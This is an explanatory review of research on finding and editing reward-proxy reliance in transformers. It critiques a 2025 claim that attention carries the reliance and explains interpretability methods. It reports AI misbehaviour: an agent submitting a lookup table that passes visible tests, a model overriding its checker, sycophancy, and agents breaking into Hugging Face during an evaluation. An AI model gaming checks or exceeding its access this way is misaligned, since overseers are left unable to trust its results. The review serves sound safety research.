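# Locating and editing reliance on reward proxies in trained transformers

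## Reward proxies and the parts of a transformer that can be edited

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, an evaluator scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The evaluator is usually a program or a second model, because people cannot read millions of answers. Its score is the proxy reward. The intended reward, called the gold or true reward in some papers, is the score that would measure what the developers want, but computing it usually takes too many resources to use it for training.

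Where the two scores differ, training can produce a model that optimizes for the proxy. Developers who notice this after training may try to correct the model, which is easier if they know which parts of the network make it rely on the proxy. Sahoo and Junkin (2025) claimed in *The Horcrux* that attention, one of the two main kinds of component in a transformer, has a disproportionate influence.

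### Visible tests and the real specification

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a C compiler and supplies a specification and some tests that the agent can run. The proxy reward is the share of these visible tests that pass. The intended reward is whether the program compiles C as the specification requires, which a second, hidden set of tests can estimate. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets this task. In one run, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looks up its input in that table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure around the agent selected programs by their visible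 score, so it kept the lookup program.

The search in that run selected among programs without changing any weights. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a small case in which training changes the weights. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its checker in another, and can rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if the checker returns True, and the true reward is 1 if the model's expression solves the original puzzle. The true reward is not used in training. An attempt counts as reward hacking if it earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and the hack rate is the share of attempts that do this. One 7-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate about 15,600 worked examples, roughly 1.2% of them cheats, and then went through reinforcement learning. Its hack rate reached 96%, and it almost always cheated by overriding the checker.

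Not every gap between the two scores is a cheat. Zhao and colleagues also describe database programs that handle each query feature separately and pass every visible test, but pass only 35% of the hidden tests because the pieces do not work together. They count this as reward hacking but say that the agent did not do it deliberately. The difference matters for editing because an edit might remove the habit behind a lookup table, but the model may be unable to produce the missing design at all.

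Skalse and colleagues (2022) give a more general definition, under which a proxy is hackable if it strictly prefers one policy (a rule for choosing outputs) to another when the first is strictly worse by the intended reward. Hackability is a property of the two reward functions. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, it does not determine whether the trained policy performs well or badly, which has to be measured.

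*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) traces the gap between the proxy and the intended goal to common sources that include checks that look only at the final answer and reward models (networks that learn to predict human preferences) that reward style or length. It also describes reward hacking that a model conceals by writing out a plausible derivation, which is one reason to look at the network's internals. The problem now reaches beyond laboratory benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seemed driven mainly by an effort to understand the evaluation's scorer.

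Anyone who checks the attempts against the intended goal can see reward hacking during training, but goal misgeneralisation appears only when conditions change. The reward may be correct, but some other feature accompanies it throughout training and later stops doing so. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin at the end of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end. It also still dodged obstacles well, so this was not simply a failure of capability. The proxy in this case is a feature of the environment rather than the score itself. For both situations, "proxy cue" here means a feature of the input that predicted reward during training, such as a visible test or the end of a level.

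### When agreement is a proxy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false, is a less obvious case of proxy reliance. It counts as one when training rewarded approval, and agreeing with users earned more approval than correcting them did.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make the condition exact. They consider training that maximises a learned reward $r$ while penalising distance from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, and rescales. Take a question on which the user holds a false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree, $m_1$ and $m_0$ the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting answers, and $Z$ the average over all answers. Then

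$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree}) - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Agreement rises exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. With invented numbers, $p = 0.30$, $m_1 = 1.5$ and $m_0 = 1.0$, $Z$ is 1.15 and agreement goes from 30% to about 39%. If the starting model agreed only 2% of the time, the same reward gap would take it to about 3%. (Real training only approximates this ideal solution, so the formula is better at giving the direction of the drift than its size.)

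There is evidence of the gap in human ratings. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also recounts how OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer whatever the user thinks is just ignorant, and Shapira and colleagues exclude such failures. If a model agreed with users just as often before preference training, the approval reward is a poor explanation of the habit.

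### One token through one layer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer adds to this vector twice, first through attention and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

An attention head moves information between positions. From each position's vector it computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying with a learned matrix. Stacking the queries and keys as rows of matrices $Q$ and $K$ gives the attention pattern, in the standard form that Sahoo and Junkin also use:

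$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Each entry of $QK^{\top}$ measures how well one position's query matches another position's key. Dividing these scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key, keeps them from growing with $d_k$. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total for its row, so the weights in a row are positive and add up to one. In a model that generates text from left to right, a position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

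Suppose that when the model is about to write a function body, only three earlier positions matter to an attention head: a visible test, a sentence of the specification and the function's name, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The corresponding weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the three value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the result by another learned matrix, and adds that output to the residual stream. If an experimenter masks the test, the other two weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27, because they must still sum to one. Masking therefore removes the test's contribution and amplifies the contributions of the other two positions.

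Once all the heads in the layer have added their outputs, the MLP takes the vector at this one position, transforms it without consulting any other position, and adds its own output. Leaving aside some rescaling, the layer computes

$$x' = x + \sum_h o_h, \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x'),$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector and $o_h$ the output of head $h$. The next layer starts from $x''$. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

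This gives four points at which one can intervene:

- An edit to the attention pattern changes where a head draws information from and in what proportions, while the values at those positions stay the same.
- An edit to a head's output changes what that head contributes to the residual stream, whatever positions it drew on.
- An edit to the residual stream changes the vector that all later components read, for instance by adding a fixed direction to it.
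- An edit to the weights changes how the model computes on every later input, with no further intervention while it runs.

These parts are not fully separate. Changing the residual stream in one layer changes the queries and keys, and hence the attention patterns, in later layers. Some edits can also be made in two equivalent ways. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) notes that one can remove a direction from the residual stream while the model runs or build the same removal into the weights. A successful edit at one point therefore does not show that the proxy is located there.

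### How to judge an edit

Proxy reliance is a counterfactual quantity: the degree to which a model's output changes when the proxy cue changes and the intended goal does not. For a task $x$, two versions $c$ and $c'$ of the cue, and some behaviour $b$ that serves the proxy, one can write it as

$$P(b \mid x, c) - P(b \mid x, c'),$$

averaged over many tasks. For sycophancy, $x$ is a factual question, the cue is the user's stated opinion, and $b$ is endorsing a particular false answer.

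For coding, Meek and colleagues use an existing benchmark, ImpossibleBench, which corrupts the tests of programming problems but leaves the specification unchanged, so a model guided by the specification has no reason to write a different program. They found that Qwen3.5-27B hacked in 27% of 60 runs on the corrupted problems and solved 75% of the originals. Strictly, measuring reliance also requires knowing how often the model special-cases the tests when they are correct, since reliance is the difference between the two rates. Tests are also legitimate evidence about what a vague specification means, so the comparison is clean only where the specification alone determines the answer.

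The hack rate alone is a bad guide to whether an edit worked, because a model that writes nothing has a hack rate of zero. Evaluations also need to report at least three other numbers: the intended pass rate on the same tasks, ability on clean tasks that offer no loophole, and the effect of a control edit of equal size. In one of the milder settings that Meek and colleagues tried, the hack rate fell from 27% to 22%, but the rate of honest submissions also fell from 60% to 50%. With 60 runs, either change could be noise, but the two should still be considered together.

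Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, come close to meeting the full standard. They call a program a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests used in training and below 0.1 on the complete ones, and they track partial successes and ordinary failures separately. Removing certain directions from the residual stream cut their model's hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or directions fitted to shuffled labels did. Coding accuracy without any evaluator fell only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.59. But ordinary failures rose, so the researchers decline to call the edit a clean mitigation.

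Studies most often leave out the control. For example, the results tables of Meek and colleagues include no random direction. Matching the size of the control edit also takes care, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and two edits of the same length can disturb a model very differently. Meek and colleagues therefore measure their edits against the natural spread of the activations. For attention, the obvious control is to mask the same number of randomly chosen heads. For weights, it is to continue training for the same length on unrelated data.

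An invented example shows how to read the four numbers together. A model attempts 100 coding tasks with a loophole in the tests and another 100 without one. Edit A, edit B and a random edit all disturb the model by the same amount.

| | Hacks | Intended passes | Ordinary failures | Passes on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 40 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| Edit A | 10 | 75 | 15 | 79 |
| Edit B | 10 | 35 | 55 | 45 |
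| Random edit | 37 | 48 | 15 | 77 |

A and B cut the hack rate equally, from 40% to 10%. Under A, intended passes rise by 25 and clean performance hardly changes, so the model is mostly solving the tasks it used to hack. Under B, the model has lost much of its ability to program, including its ability to hack. The random edit removes only three hacks, so A is unlikely to work by disturbance alone. If the random edit had also cut the hacks to about 12, A would still be a usable correction, but its success would be almost no evidence of where the proxy is located. With 100 tasks, a measured hack rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 17%, so a difference of a few points between two such edits would not be worth interpreting.

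## The 2025 claim that attention carries proxy reliance

Sahoo and Junkin presented their paper at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on robotic systems. They conclude that attention has a disproportionate influence and that masking or reweighting it makes the model rely less on misaligned features. They also conclude that changing internal representations or gradients does not consistently stop the model from using the proxy.

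This claim would be very useful if it were right. Masking a head takes no retraining and is easy to undo, so a developer could find the heads that attend to the visible tests and reduce their influence. However, the first version of the paper contains no experiment that compares attention edits with the other kinds. The abstract also exists in two forms, and the claim about attention is in the one that appears to be later. The main result in the other is that splitting tasks into 12 to 25 steps reduced the frequency of reward hacking by 34% across four failure modes.

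### The system and its measurements

The system is a hierarchy of small GPT-2-style transformers. A planner, a coordinator and four executors divide a task into subtasks, so that people can inspect the steps and see where the system starts to optimize for the proxy. Sahoo and Junkin suggest that the best number of steps is a compromise, because the steps must be fine enough to block simple exploits but coherent enough to preserve the learning signal.

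| Module | Copies | Layers in each | Heads per layer | Size of residual-stream vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 12 | 12 | 768 |
| Coordinator | 1 | 8 | 12 | 768 |
| Executor | 4 | 6 | 8 | 512 |

That makes 432 attention heads, not counting any attention that passes information between modules. If the layers follow GPT-2's usual proportions, they hold about 217 million weights, a third in attention and two thirds in the MLPs.

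The data are 1,000 training samples and 50 test samples from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose between pairs of chatbot replies. The dataset includes no robots and no tests that a model could cheat on, although the abstract is about embodied agents. The system accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so 1,000 full-length samples come to about half a million tokens. The modules could hardly have learned to write English from so little data unless they started from pretrained weights. A model that has not learned its task is poorly suited to studying how a capable model exploits a proxy.

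The mean proxy reward was −0.009, the mean true reward was −0.005, and the correlation between the two rewards was −0.283. The means do not suggest reward hacking, because the proxy mean is slightly lower than the true mean (though the scales may not be comparable). The correlation is more suggestive, since outputs with a higher proxy reward tended to have a lower true reward. But if it comes from the 50 test samples, it is compatible with an underlying correlation anywhere from about −0.52 to −0.01. Even a precise correlation would not show which part of the network relies on the proxy, because it describes only the outputs. A network that relied on the proxy through its attention heads could produce the same correlation as one that relied on it through its MLPs.

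The 34% reduction has a similar problem. If the system hacked on 20 of 50 test samples without decomposition and on 13 with it, roughly a 34% cut, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if decomposition did nothing. A result from all 1,000 samples would be much firmer, but those are the training samples. The NeurIPS checklist asks for error bars or significance tests, and Sahoo and Junkin explained their answer with "There is no need." Even if the reduction is real, decomposition is a choice about how to build a system and does not correct a model that already hacks.

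### What the attention figures contain

Supporting the claim would require applying each of the four kinds of edit (masking attention, reweighting attention, editing representations, altering gradients) to a single trained model and reporting the hack rate and the intended pass rate after each. The first version has no table of these results. Sahoo and Junkin list ablating attention heads as future work in the limitations section, which is hard to reconcile with a finding that masking them works. They also call the work a position paper in the checklist and defer releasing the code and data until the final version.

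The first version does contain three kinds of figure that look like evidence about location. One is a map of reward with the layers on one axis and time on the other. The formula behind it copies a single signal to every layer. Writing $M_{\ell,t}$ for the value at layer $\ell$ and time $t$, and $s_t$ for the signal, it amounts to

$$M_{\ell,t} = s_t \quad \text{for every } \ell.$$

All the rows are therefore identical. If the signal dips at time 30, it dips in every layer of the map, regardless of what each layer computed. An attribution would instead calculate a separate contribution for each layer.

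Each arrow in the attention diagrams joins two token positions that are eight apart (10 with 18, 11 with 19, and so on). The diagrams would have the same arrows for a model that ignored the proxy cue.

Arrows drawn from the real attention weights would be better, but still not enough. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and measured the effect on predictions. Higher weights sometimes had a greater effect, but in many cases they did not. One reason is that value vectors differ in length. The head in the earlier example gives a visible test a weight of 0.67 and a sentence of the specification a weight of 0.24. If the test's value vector has length 0.1 and the sentence's has length 1, the test adds a vector of length 0.067 to the output and the sentence adds one of length 0.24, so the diagram's thickest arrow would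 mark the input that contributes less.

The map of interventions, which has peaks at layers 3 to 7, comes closest to supporting the claim. But Sahoo and Junkin do not report the comparison that produced the peaks, so a reader can't tell which edit they made, what it changed, or whether a random edit would have changed it as much. Their configuration lists layers 3, 6 and 9 as the intervention layers. Taken literally, this means they took no measurements at layers 4, 5 and 7. Every layer also contains both attention and an MLP, so even a well-measured peak at layer 5 would not be evidence for attention over the MLP.

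*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, an anonymous conference submission that cites Sahoo and Junkin, uses a similar analysis but places the problem in an MLP instead of attention. The researchers trained three versions of a Qwen-3 model on pairs of better and worse answers: an aligned version, one that should have learned to pad its answers, and one that should have learned to flatter. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes could tell the versions apart almost perfectly from the MLP output at layer 6 of 36, compared with about 66% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The researchers also claim that steering the activations suppresses the misaligned behaviour.

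This result is weak evidence against the claim about attention, or for representation edits, because the three versions behaved alike. Their sycophancy scores were 0.408, 0.409 and 0.407, and their average answer lengths were within 3% of each other. The researchers interpret this as misalignment that behavioural tests cannot detect. A simpler explanation is that the training changed the activations without teaching the model to flatter or pad its answers, so steering had nothing to suppress.

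The paper's causal test does not establish that attention carries proxy reliance. The test pushed activations along the direction that separates the flattering version from the others, then measured whether a probe classified them as flattering. A large enough push would probably change the probe's classification even if the model's output stayed the same. The probes also read only MLP outputs, so the result at layer 6 could not have supported the claim about attention.

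### Three claims to test

The 2025 conclusion combines three claims that could be true or false separately:

- Proxy reliance sits mainly in attention.
- Masking or reweighting attention reduces it.
- Deeper edits, meaning edits to the residual stream or the weights, fail to prevent it. ("Deeper" has nothing to do with later layers here.)

One version of the second claim is true of every transformer, so it provides no evidence about the first. Information moves between positions only through attention. Suppose two prompts differ only in the visible tests, which take up the same positions in both. If an experimenter stops every head from drawing on those positions, no information about the tests can reach the rest of the text, and the model must produce the same output distribution for both prompts. Proxy reliance on that cue is then exactly zero, even if the MLPs alone compute whether a test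 is present and whether to special-case it. Deleting the tests from the prompt would have much the same effect.

The first claim therefore needs to be narrowed to the claim that a small set of heads accounts for most of the reliance. To support it, an experiment on a model that verifiably hacks would have to show that removing or replacing the outputs of a few heads eliminates most of the difference between the two cues, while doing the same to MLPs with as many weights eliminates much less. Matching the number of weights is important because "disproportionate" implies a comparison, and the MLPs in a GPT-2-style network have twice as many weights as the attention layers. The heads should also matter less to the intended task than to the proxy. Otherwise, the experimenter may just have found the heads that the model uses to read code.

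The claim would look wrong if the MLPs turned out to matter as much as attention, or if the reliance were spread over so many heads that removing them ruined the model. A mixed result is quite likely, in which some heads retrieve the cue and some MLPs use it to trigger cheating. It would then be misleading to locate the reliance in either one alone.

The second claim would be supported if masking or reweighting a few chosen heads had an effect like edit A's in the earlier invented example, while the same edit to random heads did little. A result like edit B's would count against the claim.

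It would also count against the claim if the model moved to another proxy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens with reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution*. When developers reduce a reward model's preference for one feature, such as length, training against the corrected reward model pushes the new model towards a correlated feature, such as a confident style. An audit of the reward model can miss this because it uses different answers from those the newly trained model produces.

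The parallel with attention edits is imperfect, because masking a head in a finished model adds no new training pressure. But softmax redistributes the masked positions' weight to the remaining positions, one of which may hold another cue. For example, an experimenter who masks attention to a user's stated opinion should check whether the model now gives more weight to the user's claim to be an expert. It would be sensible to run that check on answers the edited model itself produces, following Lamparth and colleagues.

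The third claim is the hardest to pin down, mostly because "consistently" is ambiguous. If it means only that deeper edits sometimes fail, the claim is true but uninteresting, and probably true of attention edits as well. If it means that deeper edits generally fail, there is already evidence against the claim. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) reduced targeted biases by editing the internals of trained reward models, without making the models worse at scoring answers.

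Read literally, the third claim also conflicts with the one about attention edits. Masking a whole head removes its output $o_h$ from the residual stream. Leaving the head unmasked and subtracting $o_h$ afterwards gives the identical result, as does setting the head's output weights to zero. So if the mask works, this representation edit and this weight change work too. The third claim makes sense only if it is about the methods researchers use to find edits, such as fitting one fixed direction or training with an altered loss. These methods might miss corrections that a search over heads would find.

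One could test this version by applying the usual methods to the same model, tuning each with equal effort and making sure the edits disturb the model equally. If attention edits reduced proxy reliance more than the other methods did across several models and tasks, the claim would have good support. It would be weakened if a fixed direction or a gradient edit regularly did as well.

A failed deeper edit is, on its own, weak evidence that attention carries proxy reliance. The 2025 system has only 432 heads, which can be tried one at a time, but a residual-stream vector with 768 entries has infinitely many directions, and the experimenter may have picked a bad one or applied it at the wrong layer. A gradient edit can also fail because the extra training was too short. Such a failure should count in favour of attention only if the same method has been shown to remove some other known behaviour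 from the same model.

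## How a proxy is located: attribution, patching, ablation and probes

Researchers have several ways to measure how much each component matters, which they use to determine whether a few attention heads account for most of a model's proxy reliance. Attribution calculates how much each component adds to the output. Ablation and patching change a component and measure how the output responds. Probes test whether a component's activations contain particular information. These methods can produce conflicting results for the same model because they measure different quantities.

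Reward models are convenient for comparing these methods because their output is a single number. A reward model is usually a language model whose last step scores the response it has just read, instead of producing a probability for each possible next token. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) adapted the standard methods to reward models and tested them on two 8-billion-parameter models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The results are about how a network computes a proxy reward, and a chat model trained on that reward could rely on it through quite different components.

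### Attribution

The score depends on the residual-stream vector at the last token after the last layer, $h_{\text{final}}$. The model multiplies this vector by a learned vector $w$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$r = w \cdot h_{\text{final}} + b.$$

The vector $h_{\text{final}}$ is the token's initial embedding plus everything that the layers added:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell} \left(\text{attn}_\ell + \text{mlp}_\ell\right).$$

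Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

$$r = w \cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell} \left(w \cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w \cdot \text{mlp}_\ell\right) + b.$$

Each term is one component's contribution to the score. Both models have 32 layers, which makes 64 components. Subtracting the worse response's contributions from the better one's, term by term, shows how much each component adds to the gap between their scores. If the last MLP contributes 3 to the better response and −1 to the worse one, it accounts for 4 points of the gap. One could also split each attention term into its heads, but Nadaf reports only whole attention layers.

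Before scoring, these models divide $h_{\text{final}}$ by a measure of its overall size and multiply each entry by a learned constant. The formula leaves out both operations, and so do Nadaf's attributions, although including them in the terms would make the decomposition exact. Since the size can differ between two responses, the attributed gap is only approximate. ArmoRM also scores 19 objectives separately and weights them according to the prompt. Nadaf uses the plain average of the 19 vectors as $w$, so the terms for ArmoRM add up to a number that the model doesn't output.

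In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 response pairs in each category (helpfulness, safety and correctness). In Skywork, the MLPs just before it were in the top ten almost as often. Results for ArmoRM were more mixed, and its next-to-last attention layer was in the top ten for about half of the safety and correctness pairs.

The last MLPs must be working on information that attention delivered. Responses usually end in the same marker, and those that do have the same embedding at the last token, so without attention they would all get the same score. It therefore doesn't follow that MLPs hold the reward signal and that Sahoo and Junkin had it backwards.

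Attribution measures only what a component adds along $w$, so it misses effects that pass through later components. Suppose a head in layer 10 detects flattery and writes the result at right angles to $w$, and an MLP in layer 31 turns it into 4 points of reward. The head gets an attribution of 0 and the MLP gets 4, even though the bonus would disappear without the head.

The same problem affects Nadaf's measure of when a preference forms. It applies $w$ to the vector after each layer and finds the first layer at which the gap between two responses' scores reaches half its final value. This happened about 90% of the way through the network in Skywork and between 64% and 78% of the way through in ArmoRM, depending on the category. The network could have computed which response was better much earlier and stored the result in a direction that $w$ does not pick up.

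### Ablation and patching

Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros or an average. Patching replaces it with the component's output on a different input. In both cases the rest of the network then runs as usual, so the measured change includes whatever the component does through later layers. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, write the effect as

$$\text{IE} = P\big(y(x) \mid z = z_x\big) - P\big(y(x) \mid \text{do}(z = \tilde z)\big),$$

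where $z_x$ is the component's normal output on input $x$, $\tilde z$ is the replacement, "do" means that the experimenter has forced the value, and $P$ is some measure of the model's output $y$. For a reward model, $P$ can simply be the score.

The result of an ablation depends heavily on what replaces the component's output. A component may never output zeros in normal use, so zeroing it can cause later layers to malfunction for reasons unrelated to the proxy. An average output is closer to normal, but it preserves whatever the averaged inputs have in common. If they all contain visible tests, the average may still carry the information that a test is present. Patching from a well-matched input avoids both problems, because it changes only what differs between the two inputs.

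Patching can also run in two directions. To test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, one runs the model on the input with the cue and patches in the component's output from the input without it. To test whether the component is enough to produce the behaviour, one does the reverse.

Nadaf used patching to test whether a component's attribution predicts its causal importance. Nadaf ran the model on a preferred response, replaced one component's output with its output on the rejected response, and measured the change in the score. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest effects came from the MLPs in layers 0 and 1 and the attention in layer 0. On its correctness pair, they came from attention in layers 11, 9 and 14. The late MLPs with the largest attributions had effects near zero.

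Nadaf then ranked the 64 components twice, once by the size of their attributions and once by the size of their patching effects. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

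Nadaf concludes that attribution does not predict causal importance. This is right in general, because a component can affect the output entirely through later layers, but these correlations are poor evidence for it.

One reason is that each correlation comes from a single pair of responses. The p-value of 0.0002 for Skywork on helpfulness was calculated across the 64 components, so it is not evidence that another pair would give a similar result. Nadaf probably used one pair per correlation because of the computing time. Patching every component took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for attribution, so covering all 695 or so pairs would have taken about two weeks of computing per model. Nadaf acknowledges the limitation but considers the overall conclusion robust because it held across both models.

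A more serious problem is that the library matches the two responses by position, copying activations across one position at a time from the beginning. The prompt is the same in both runs, so patching there changes nothing. But suppose the preferred response begins "Paris is the capital" and the rejected one begins "I think it might". The patch then puts layer 0's output for "I" in the position of "Paris". At layer 0 that output depends largely on the word itself, so the patch partly swaps the input. The original word's embedding remains, so later layers receive a mixture of two words.

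The size of the effects suggests that this happened. Replacing Skywork's first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points, but the average gap between preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness category was only 6.4. Swapping the whole response would change the score by exactly that pair's gap, so unless the gap was nearly five times the average, the patch did something much more disruptive than transferring the rejected response's qualities. The middle attention layers had effects of 13 to 16 points on the correctness pair, which are also large compared with that category's average gap of 4.5. Of these results, they come closest to supporting the claim about attention, but they have the same problem.

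The near-zero effects of the late MLPs are also suspicious. Nadaf's explanation is that when one late MLP changes, parallel paths compensate. That can't be true of the last MLP, which had the largest attribution on the helpfulness pair (5.60 points), because no later component could compensate. If the patch replaced its output at the last token of one response with its output at the last token of the other, $w \cdot h_{\text{final}}$ would change by exactly the difference in attribution.

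More likely, the patch never reached the last token. If the preferred response has 120 tokens and the rejected one has 90, the library leaves the final 30 positions unpatched. The score depends on the last MLP only through its output at the last position, so the measured effect is zero no matter how much the MLP matters. If the rejected response is longer, the last position receives an activation from the middle of that response, so the comparison is still wrong.

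Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose a different check of attribution, which tests whether one component's attribution rises and falls with its patching effect across many inputs. A method could do well on this check but badly at ranking components in the same order as patching does on one input, or the reverse. They also recommend reporting uncertainty over a diverse set of inputs, and three pairs per model are too few for that.

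A better experiment for proxy reliance would use two inputs of equal length that differ only in the cue. To search for the heads behind sycophancy, for example, one could change the city in "I think the answer is Lyon" and leave everything else alone. One can then express each effect as a share of the total difference that the cue makes:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{without cue}}}{M_{\text{with cue}} - M_{\text{without cue}}},$$

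where $M$ is the score or the probability of the behaviour, and the patch carries a component's output from the run with the cue into the run without it. Barez and colleagues warn that this share can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes unstable when the cue makes little difference in the first place. In that case there is also little proxy reliance to locate.

### Two toy circuits

Even a perfect patching experiment can give misleading results if it tests one component at a time. Suppose a reward model gives an answer 8 points if it opens with flattery and 2 points if the flattery is removed. Heads A and B each send a signal of 1 to the last token if they detect flattery, and 0 otherwise. An MLP combines the signals $a$ and $b$ into a number $g$, and the score is $2 + 6g$.

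In one version of the circuit, either head suffices:

$$g = \min(1,\ a + b).$$

In the other, the MLP responds only if both heads send a signal:

$$g = \max(0,\ a + b - 1).$$

The two versions give the same score to every answer, so nobody could tell them apart from the outputs. Removing heads does tell them apart:

| | Either head suffices | Both heads required |
|---|---|---|
| Score with flattery, no edit | 8 | 8 |
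| Fall after removing A | 0 | 6 |
| Fall after removing B | 0 | 6 |
| Sum of the two separate falls | 0 | 12 |
| Fall after removing both | 6 | 6 |
| Rise after patching A's signal into the answer without flattery | 6 | 0 |

If either head is enough for the MLP to produce the flattery bonus, removing one has no effect, but removing both eliminates the bonus. An experimenter who tested the heads separately would conclude that neither matters. If the MLP requires both heads, removing either one eliminates the bonus, so each seems to account for 100% of it. The joint effect is then smaller than the sum of the separate effects, because removing both heads eliminates the same bonus as removing one.

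Patching A's signal into the answer without flattery has the opposite result from removing it. Head A appears to account for the whole effect in the circuit where removing it changed nothing, and for none of the effect in the circuit where removing it eliminated the effect. If the heads' signals have no component along $w$, attribution instead assigns all 6 points to the MLP in both circuits.

Masking A alone would remove the flattery bonus from the circuit that requires both heads. It would fail in the circuit with a backup, and a developer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that attention edits don't work. Real networks probably contain both arrangements, along with heads whose effects add up.

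The 432 heads in Sahoo and Junkin's system form 93,096 pairs and many more groups of three, so testing every combination is impractical. Researchers instead use search methods to find a circuit, a set of components that reproduces a behaviour by itself. Mondorf and colleagues judge a circuit by three criteria. It is faithful if the model behaves the same when they ablate everything outside it, minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary, and complete if it contains everything that contributes to the behaviour.

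Their own search optimises for faithfulness and small size but not completeness. This is a sensible way to find a mechanism that can do a task, and in tests on small transformers with known circuits, it recovered every neuron. It is less suitable for finding everything a developer would have to remove. In the example where either head suffices, the smallest faithful circuit contains the MLP and one head, so masking that head would leave the backup head in place.

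The same study shows why circuits are worth testing on other tasks. Mondorf and colleagues trained a 58-million-parameter transformer to edit strings and found a circuit for each operation. The circuit for repeating a string also copied strings correctly 90% of the time, although the circuit for copying could not repeat them at all. Similarly, a circuit that accounts for hacking might also be used for a lot of ordinary programming, which masking the circuit would damage.

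Barez and colleagues turn these concerns into three scores. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears after ablating the chosen components. Sufficiency is the share that remains after ablating everything else. Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effects on other behaviours. If either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce the behaviour, A alone has a necessity of zero but the pair has a high one, so it helps to score groups as well as single heads. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing the chosen group with random groups of the same size.

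### Heads that track a reward

A simpler approach is to look for heads whose attention changes with the reward. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, in *Reward Is Enough*. They were studying whether a model can improve its answers without weight updates when the prompt contains its earlier attempts and a score for each.

For each of 100 creative writing tasks, they put five earlier attempts in the prompt and randomly labelled each attempt with a reward of 1 or 10. They made a second prompt, identical except that every reward was 1. For each head, they calculated how much its attention to each attempt differed between the two prompts, and correlated that difference with the random label.

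In the last 32 layers, attention to an attempt correlated positively with its reward in 249 of the 2,048 heads and negatively in 348 (p < 0.05). About 102 heads would pass this threshold by chance. The correlated heads were more common in the earlier layers, with about 30 per layer in the first six of the 32 and about 12 per layer in the last six.

Randomising the labels was a good choice because otherwise a head that responded to good writing would seem to respond to high rewards. The experiment therefore gives decent evidence that the labels change the attention patterns of many heads. However, the baseline label was always 1, so only the attempts labelled 10 had a different number from the baseline. A head that reacts to any changed number would also count as sensitive to reward. Repeating the experiment with the word "Reward" replaced by something irrelevant, such as "Page", would test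 for this.

The effects may also be small. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is statistically significant, even though the label then explains less than 1% of the variation in a head's attention.

Most importantly, the head count measures only attention, and Serrano and Smith's results show that attention can shift without changing the output. Later layers may not use what a head adds, or another head may cancel it. Conversely, a head can attend to every attempt equally and still carry the reward to later layers in its value vectors. The experiment did not examine MLPs, so it can't show that attention matters more than they do. Song and colleagues report that answers improved less when they set all the rewards to zero, but they ran that test on GPT-4.1 models. The test shows that the labels as a whole affect the output, but it doesn't link the effect to particular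 heads.

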